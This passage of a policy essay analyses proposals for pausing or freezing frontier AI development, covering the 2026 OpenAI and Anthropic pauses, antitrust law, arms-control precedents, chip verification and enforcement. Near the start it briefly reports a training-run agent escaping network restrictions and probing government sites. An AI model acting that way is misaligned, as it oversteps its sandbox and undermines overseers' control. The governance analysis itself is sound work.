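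The pause took OpenAI out of the race only briefly. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had classed it as the company's first model with a critical level of cyberattack capability. Construction also continued, and OpenAI's newsletter *Pacing our model development* announced in those weeks that the company had joined a data centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. At 700 chips a megawatt, the finished site would hold about 5.6 million chips.

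The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run for good, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

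That pause ended on 1 October, when training resumed after 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, so a rival that relied on this announcement would have thought training was still paused for three weeks after it had resumed. The rival would also have had to take OpenAI's word on some of the fixes. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

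Competitors kept releasing models during OpenAI's pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. They must have trained these models well before the pause, so the releases don't show that either company sped up to take advantage of it, but neither announced a matching pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had already told reporters in August that others needed to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

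Anthropic's delay is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to better protect the weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to safety projects. In a note quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

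These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop its most important work within days and survive, but weak evidence about whether rivals would all keep to a joint pause. This is because OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own date, scope and conditions for resuming, and neither made its pause depend on anyone else's.

### Who expects rivals to stop

Amodei concludes that companies can't do this by themselves. According to UA.News, he wrote that the only way to ensure wide compliance is to put the rules into law. He still rejects a general pause, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under his plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry would set the pace together, and the United States would seek cooperation with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. The last part may be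 hard to negotiate, since China would have to slow down and accept having fewer chips.

More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. They are asking for less than a freeze, because governments can pay for the tools before they agree on when to use them. It is also a sensible first step if the developers are in an assurance game, where each mainly lacks a way to see what the others are doing.

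Supporters of a full halt dispute that a company or state would gain by racing while its rivals hold still. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, including its makers. In that case, racing alone would be worse than holding still, even for the winner. If every government believed this, a halt would need little enforcement against governments themselves. Most governments don't, so Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that its members would back with force.

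Critics expect a rival to keep developing AI during a freeze. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because those who wanted it to stop were reacting to its lead over China, Condon reported. Others doubt that any treaty would hold. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it had renounced. That convention had no inspections, and germ research, like research into AI methods, is easy to hide in ordinary laboratories. Compliance would be easier to check if a treaty covered only very large clusters of chips.

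*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a different objection to the critics. It accepts that countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma if racing were always each one's best choice, but argues that racing is worth less than its advocates think and makes the opponent more likely to race too. The argument is strongest if China's leaders are undecided and weakest if they have already committed to catching up at any cost.

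### What a pause would do to the American lead over China

The American lead is short enough for the objection to matter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, described earlier, puts the gap between them at about four months, or nearly eight if public benchmarks overstate the open models' performance, as private tests suggest.

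The table shows where Chinese developers would stand if American ones stopped completely and Chinese ones did not. It measures the gap in months of progress at today's pace.

| Chinese lag today | After a six-week US pause | After 18 months at full Chinese pace | After 18 months at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.6 months behind | 14 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| 8 months | 6.6 months behind | 10 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
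| 12 months | 10.6 months behind | 6 months ahead | 3 months behind |

Half pace is plausible because Chinese developers would have fewer new methods and model outputs to learn from if the leaders stopped. They also have far fewer advanced chips. But they would have 18 months to hire discouraged American researchers, and their government might spend much more if it saw a chance to take the lead.

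The China objection is therefore weak against pauses like those of 2026. Even with the shortest lag in the table, Anthropic could wait six weeks and stay ahead of Chinese developers, though it might well fall behind OpenAI. The objection is strong against an 18-month freeze that binds only Americans, since China would take the lead in five of the six cases. It doesn't apply to a freeze that China joins and that both sides can verify.

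Trump's claim that America leads "by a lot" doesn't support his conclusion well, because a country with a large lead could pause briefly with little risk of losing it. If the lead is only a few months, as the evidence suggests, a pause would be riskier, but years of racing have also given America less security than he implies.

Nobody knows whether China would join a freeze. At their meeting in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe, according to Condon. The agreement gives each side a way to reassure the other but doesn't limit what either may build. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader may wait. If states behave the same way, China will be more willing to freeze development once it has caught up, and the United States will have to decide whether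 a stable freeze is worth losing its lead.

### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act makes it legally risky for American companies to agree among themselves to hold. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products looks like one. Holding would also save the companies money, which tends to make antitrust officials suspicious. In the example of the two data centres, each company kept $40 billion when both held and $30 billion when both built. Executives who join a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

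Good intentions are a poor defence in US antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was unsafe, and held that this was a question for Congress. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation against smog, and settled without admitting wrongdoing.

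A company may still pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Announcing that it will stop if its competitors do carries more legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts, after the company used an investor call to tell its only rival how it would price if the rival cooperated. Officials would probably hesitate to prosecute a company for an essay offering a conditional pause, since the offer would concern safety and not prices. But a cautious company lawyer might still advise against including the offer, even though it would reassure rivals more than anything else in the essay.

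There are lawful ways around the antitrust problem. Companies may lobby together for a law that restrains them all. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, though private plaintiffs could still sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that keep to the terms have a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption that lets developers agree on safety limits and start dates but not on prices or customers. A compulsory freeze avoids the problem because companies don't need to agree with each other to obey a law.

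### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

Antitrust law doesn't apply to agreements between states, and states have tried temporary freezes without a written agreement. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin in Geneva. The United States exploded 37 devices in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, then stopped. Britain also joined the suspension.

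The moratorium lasted almost three years without inspectors. Other countries could detect large explosions in the air from far away, so neither side could secretly break it on any important scale. The rules for small experiments were vaguer. In 1960 and 1961, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran several dozen experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, and the government considered them compatible with its promise.

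Nothing stopped either side from preparing to test again. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume that autumn. The Soviet Union announced the resumption at the end of August and began on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a major series in the atmosphere. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

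In terms of the payoff table, the chance of detection was close to 1, but the only penalty was that the other side would start testing too. The Soviet Union also gained several months by choosing the date. An AI developer could gain a similar head start during a freeze on training by assembling the data, code and chips for a huge run and waiting. Governments could reduce this advantage by requiring notice before anyone resumed and by letting inspectors look for preparations as well as training.

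The talks eventually produced a permanent rule. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to police a ban on underground tests, so those tests continued for decades. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons.

### The freeze on missile launchers in 1972

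The SALT I Interim Agreement is a closer parallel to a freeze on compute. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop starting new fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and to limit missile launchers on submarines. The agreement was to last five years while they negotiated a lasting treaty. Each side could finish the land-based launchers it had under construction on 1 July. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors.

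The agreement didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile:

*warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher*

In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. By 1975 it had fitted 550 of its silos with Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each instead of the older Minuteman's one. It also put new missiles with about ten warheads each on 31 submarines, which together had 496 launch tubes and could carry roughly 5,000 warheads. The Soviet Union followed with its own multiple-warhead missiles from the mid-1970s.

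The freeze stopped a rapid Soviet build-up of silos, but launcher counts left out most of the growth in what the missiles could destroy. The number of warheads in the 550 silos tripled in about five years. On the estimates given earlier, better methods might let AI developers match that increase in 18 months with a fixed stock of chips.

Both sides knew about multiple warheads when they signed. American officials did not want to give up a technology in which they led, and satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. That lead also helped them accept unequal limits of 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Leaving out multiple warheads therefore made the freeze easier to sign but less effective. When the five years ended in 1977, both governments said they would keep to the limits while they continued negotiating. SALT II, signed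 in 1979, restricted missiles with multiple warheads, but by then both sides had deployed them in large numbers, and the US Senate never approved the treaty.

A freeze on AI chips at present holdings would start from a much larger inequality. If Lacalle's figures are right, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. China would presumably ask for room to grow, as coastal states without large fleets did in the tuna negotiations. The United States could instead offer equal limits on the largest training runs, which would let it keep its extra chips for serving customers while neither country trained a stronger model than the other.

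## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

Satellites can photograph data centres as easily as missile silos, but the images don't show how many chips are inside or whether they are training a model. The most complete plan for checking this is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wrote it for a halt that could last decades, but inspectors would do much of the same work in an 18-month freeze.

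The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 probably took about 20 times that, so the ban would push developers well below today's frontier. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to allow for better methods. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could add at most 10²³ FLOP of further training to an existing model. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site.

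MIRI wants a halt, so a second opinion on whether one is enforceable is useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, which use security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. The researchers think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the tools either don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat. The study also considers projects that use thousands of chips, whereas the draft covers projects with as few as 17.

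### Declaring chips and matching them with sales

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find its chip clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips, and those with small clusters could use them remotely after the move. Companies know what they own, but no government is known to have a complete register. The 120 days would take more than a fifth of an 18-month freeze, so a government that wanted a short freeze should start counting chips before it begins.

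The inspector then compares the registers with the chipmakers' sales. If the makers have sold 5 million AI chips and owners declare 4.9 million, the 2% gap amounts to 100,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run. Most of the gap would probably have an innocent explanation, such as chips in transit or in a scrapyard. To shrink it, Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until an inspector had certified their destruction, and would have inspectors follow new chips from the factory. Following chips would be fairly easy at TSMC, but China would have to open its own factories too.

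Smuggling past US export controls gives the best evidence of how many chips go missing. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is about a tenth of the roughly 1.3 million leading chips that Nvidia's four largest American cloud customers bought from it that year. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. That December, US prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export $160 million worth.

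Nvidia says the authorities and the press have found only negligible diversion, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its claim covers only detected cases. The think tank also estimated undetected ones, so both could be right.

The current chip controls are harder to enforce than a joint freeze in one respect, because Beijing has no reason to help Washington enforce them. In a joint freeze, China would have promised to look for smuggled chips. The smuggling figures are therefore better evidence of what private traders can do than of what would happen if both governments cooperated. They are also weak evidence of what a government that wanted to cheat could do.

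### The chip-tracking bills

Congress is close to passing three bills that would either make chips easier to trace or restrict China's access to them. All three were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed agreed on 3 December to include them in the final version. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

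| Bill | What it would do | Use in a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track or audit advanced AI chips sent abroad | Would help locate exported chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | Stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote use | Would slow China but not the United States |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China | Would limit new Chinese factories |

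Only the Chip Security Act is about verification. A government could satisfy it with site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or chips that signal their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calling these demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. The claim of infeasibility is hard to believe, because on 30 November Nvidia announced that companies renting out its chips abroad would have to install software that can show where the chips are.

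The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or come at very short notice. She says she has no legal experience, and the final text may differ, but she is right about inspections, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

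The act would leave large gaps in enforcing a freeze. It covers exports, but most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. It would show where a chip is but not what it is being used for, and officials couldn't switch off a missing chip. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to confirm its licence before going online. That would come close to an enforceable freeze on chips. It would also let whoever issued the licences shut down computing in other countries, so foreign governments might well refuse to buy the chips.

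### Finding undeclared sites

Unregistered chips still need a physical site and electricity. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each site is to find, and how long its chips would need for a training run. These times are based on their optimistic assumption that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Chips in one place | Difficulty of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
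|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Probably hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Hard | 2 years | 200 years |

A freeze at 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier to police than the draft's ban at 10²⁴. During an 18-month freeze, a cheat would need about 2,100 chips running the whole time to reach 10²⁶, but only about 21 to reach 10²⁴. The 2,100 chips would draw around three megawatts, about as much as a large hospital or a small factory. Intelligence agencies might miss a site of that size, and they would also suspect many innocent ones.

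*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Power records and satellite images are still useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

The draft would let inspectors make surprise visits, called challenge inspections, with the approval of a council that at first consists of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, which seems to let either country block a visit to its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Even so, no member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a wrong accusation is embarrassing.

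Developers can also spread one training run over several places. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across multiple data centres in 2023, but inspectors could find sites as big as those. Training over ordinary internet connections is more worrying because each site can be small. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect led a public project of this kind, INTELLECT-1, with computers on three continents. The model had 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens. A rough rule gives the size of the run:

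*training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens*

That comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. In early 2026, a public project called Covenant-72B trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or eight times as much. That is about half the size at which the draft would ban a run, and about 1/200 of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Both projects recruited participants openly, so they don't show whether anyone could do this in secret. Scher and colleagues would ban research on training methods that work outside monitored sites, but much of that research is already public.

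### Telling training from serving

At a declared site, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. Cloud companies already collect some data on how customers use their machines, and many sites measure power use. The draft would add resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and limits on the speed of connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than serving users does, so the limits would make large-scale training impractical while still letting a company serve its customers.

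Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the chips do much the same work when the model writes practice answers as when it answers customers. An inspector who relied on power and network readings could mistake this training for ordinary service, or accuse a company of training when it was only handling heavy customer demand.

The inspector could also ask the operator to list every job and then rerun a random sample on trusted chips. The chance of catching at least one false entry is:

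*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false entries)^(number of jobs rerun)*

If 1% of the entries in an operator's list of jobs are false, rerunning a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one. But a sample can't include a job that the operator left off the list. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the declared jobs add up to the site's total computing, which inspectors could estimate from power meters. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error in that estimate could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months.

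Chips with reliable built-in monitoring would reduce the error, but Scher and colleagues think they are two to five years away. Owners might also have to replace older, insecure chips, and a freeze on new chips would prevent this unless it allowed replacements. An 18-month freeze starting soon would rely mainly on people, cameras and meters. Where these can't give enough assurance, the draft would require the chips to be switched off, which is effective but would disrupt any hospital or bank using them.

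### Listening to insiders

People who work on a secret project can report it even if monitoring equipment doesn't detect it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. It mainly covers staff responsible for managing those risks, so an engineer who noticed a forbidden training run might not be protected. Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers federal protection. The draft treaty also provides for rewards for whistleblowers, protected channels to the international inspectors, and interviews with researchers.

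A secret project can employ many people without any of them reporting it, because they share the same fears and loyalties. If each of 1,000 people instead had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, somebody almost certainly would. The secret Soviet germ weapons programme had a huge staff, but Western governments learned its full extent only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Whistleblowers are more likely to help in an American company, where staff change jobs often and can hire a lawyer. Even there, a project that used AI for most of its research would have fewer people who could report it.

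### What a government could enforce about knowledge

AI methods could keep improving during a freeze on chips, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their proposed treaty would cover the design of better AI chips and work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials would prohibit some of this research, including funding, teaching or publishing it, and monitor the rest. Medical and other specialised research could continue as long as it didn't advance general abilities. No country has a law like this for AI.

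Large experiments are the easiest to control because they need chips that inspectors already monitor. Small experiments are harder to control because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and about half of the pretraining inventions in Barnett's catalogue would have been possible with eight. If methods still improved threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about three chips after 18 months to prevent the same capabilities.

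A government can require a company to guard its model weights and punish anyone who sells them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the draft limits further training of those models instead.

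Employment rules could work at large companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research. Officials could order a company to close a team, then check its payroll and interview the staff. But they couldn't stop the staff from having ideas. The same engineers often maintain existing products too, so it would be hard to tell who had broken the rule.

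Publication is the hardest to restrict in the United States. The closest precedent is the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. The courts therefore never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional.

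Nuclear secrecy also had advantages that AI secrecy would lack. In 1946 the government and its contractors held most of the important knowledge, and a bomb needed uranium or plutonium that few people could make. AI researchers have published their methods for decades. Chips are a better parallel to plutonium, which is an argument for putting most of the effort into controlling them.

The free-speech objection to a publication ban is serious. American courts are very reluctant to let officials block a publication in advance, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A ban would also put the practical benefits of open science at risk. Outside researchers find mistakes in companies' safety claims, and a paper explaining how a model works inside may help people both control and improve it. A ban would leave the companies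 with even more knowledge that nobody else had.

An 18-month freeze could avoid most of this fight by not restricting publication. Congress could restrict large experiments and model weights at the leading companies and allow small-scale research to continue. Effective compute would then grow somewhat, and the freeze's other limits would have to allow for that growth. This approach would not work for a halt of decades, because the gains from research would add up until ordinary computers were powerful enough to be dangerous.

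### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside a company, called embedded evaluators, can watch research that a power meter can't distinguish from other work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people with company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

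METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details could help others develop AI faster. This is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator.

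METR could still publicly disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own evaluators, and no law requires them to have any. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, for the evaluation and also runs a joint business group with it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in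 an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Evaluators would find it easier to check compliance with a freeze than to assess risk, as they do now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. "We have started no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP since 1 March" is such a claim, and an evaluator could confirm it without revealing trade secrets. When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, an embedded evaluator could have told its rivals that day. To do this under a freeze, evaluators would need full access to compute records and a legal duty to report breaches to a regulator, which should also choose and pay them.

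### Penalties for companies

Existing fines are far too small to outweigh the gain from cheating, even if detection were certain. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while the secret data centre in the earlier example earned $6.7 billion a year. A larger fine would help, but a company that expected to win the whole market might still cheat and pay it.

Taking away the model, as the Sanders-Casar bill would allow, is a better deterrent and has a precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the facial recognition software it had developed with users' pictures. But an AI developer's engineers would still remember what they had learned. The bill's prison terms would worry executives more than a fine that shareholders pay.

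Courts are slow, and a company could finish training its model while it appealed. A regulator could instead order a suspicious training run to stop at once, then investigate. If the suspicion is wrong, this does little harm because the developer can resume the run. A cloud company could enforce the order within hours by cutting off the developer's access to the chips.

### Penalties for states

Under the draft treaty, members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could disrupt a dangerous project if those failed. The threat of force might be credible against a small country, but hardly against one with nuclear weapons. The United States and China could also each block action by the council that runs the treaty, so in practice each would have to deter the other with its own measures, including a return to the AI race.

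Ordinary sanctions are too slow for a short freeze. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted limits in an interim deal in November 2013. Over that time, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000. A state that broke an 18-month freeze in month 6 would not feel the effects of sanctions until month 24, six months after the freeze had ended, if inspectors took three months to prove the breach, governments took three more to agree on sanctions, and the sanctions took a year to hurt.

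Governments can punish breaches faster if they agree on the penalties in advance. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, old UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

Cutting off supplies works faster still. The United States could stop chip deliveries and the servicing of chipmaking machines. China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, and by May a shortage had forced Ford to close a car factory in Chicago for a week. Each country can therefore hurt the other well within 18 months, though stopping chip deliveries would do little if the freeze had already stopped them. Slower sanctions could still deter a breach if the treaty kept them in force after the freeze ended, or if it cut the violator's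 share under the permanent rules.

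## How long a freeze should last and how it ends

How a company behaves during an 18-month freeze depends partly on what it expects to happen after the 18 months. A company that expects the freeze to lapse will spend the time stockpiling chips and methods, while one that expects it to become permanent will fight it from the first day or move its researchers abroad.

### Four ways out

| The freeze ends | Who gains from delay | If permanent rules never come |
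|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Opponents of permanent rules | The freeze lapses and the race resumes |
| On a date that a vote can extend | Whichever side wins when the vote fails | It lapses or continues, depending on the default |
| When developers reach a safety milestone | Developers outside the freeze, and people who want a permanent ban | Development resumes without them, or never if nobody passes |
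| When permanent rules take effect | People who want a permanent ban | The freeze continues indefinitely |

A fixed end date is the easiest to plan around, but a company that dislikes the draft rules only has to keep the legislature arguing until the date arrives. The date can also slip. In January 2012, researchers who had made bird flu spread between ferrets agreed with colleagues to stop such work for 60 days, but didn't resume for a year.

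A freeze can be extended repeatedly, because each time the new end date arrives, people may again prefer to wait a little longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water.

A safety milestone depends on the quality of the test. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with an 80% risk would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Such tests catch obviously dangerous systems but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the model, they still improve on a fixed delay, provided that decision-makers act on the results. In practice, companies would push for an easy test,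 and people who want a permanent ban would push for one that no system could pass.

A freeze that lasts until permanent rules take effect can't end before those rules are in place, but its supporters can prolong it by rejecting every proposed set of rules, as they could under Sanders's data centre bill. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) argues that temporary bans usually get extended, because the coalition that won the ban still exists and the restricted industry is poorer. Singapore and Texas did lift their data centre pauses, but both governments wanted the industry to keep growing.

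A legislature could reduce the advantage of stalling by writing fallback rules into the freeze. For example, the freeze could end after 18 months, and a strict licence system could take over automatically if Congress had passed nothing else. Stalling would leave companies with strict licences and campaigners without a freeze, so both would have a reason to negotiate as long as each side disliked the fallback. The law could also allow one short extension if Congress had passed the permanent rules but officials weren't ready to apply them, as happened with the Alaskan fishing licences.

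### The recombinant-DNA pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists worldwide to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself. Most other work could continue.

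Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes how about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, the following February to decide what should happen next. Panels had drafted rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The scientists also discussed using weakened bacteria and viruses that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted their statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

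The pause lasted seven months. Interim rules then covered the 16 months until the full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. Officials didn't substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978.

Berg's committee had asked scientists to wait until they understood the hazards better or could contain them, but nobody could fully assess the hazards without doing some of the experiments. The conference date probably did more than this milestone to end the pause, because it forced scientists to settle for rules that were good enough to start with.

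These scientists were fiercely competitive and didn't always keep their promises. A few years earlier, NIH had made researchers sign an agreement on precautions before it sent them samples of hybrid viruses, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke it. The 1974 pause was easier to keep because it was short and public and left researchers plenty of other work. Most of them also depended on public grants, which they might lose if they violated the pause. They had little to gain from a secret experiment, since they had to publish a discovery to get credit for it.

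The last reason hardly applies to AI companies, which can sell access to a model without saying how they trained it. They also have far more money at stake than the scientists did, since Genentech, which made genetic engineering a business, started only in 1976, after the pause had ended. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each data centre cost $10 billion a year, so leaving one idle for seven months would waste $5.8 billion. If a freeze covered only certain kinds of training, the company could use the data centre's chips to serve customers and would lose much less. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for short pauses on particular experiments, like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, than for a freeze on construction.

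### The virus-research pause of 2014

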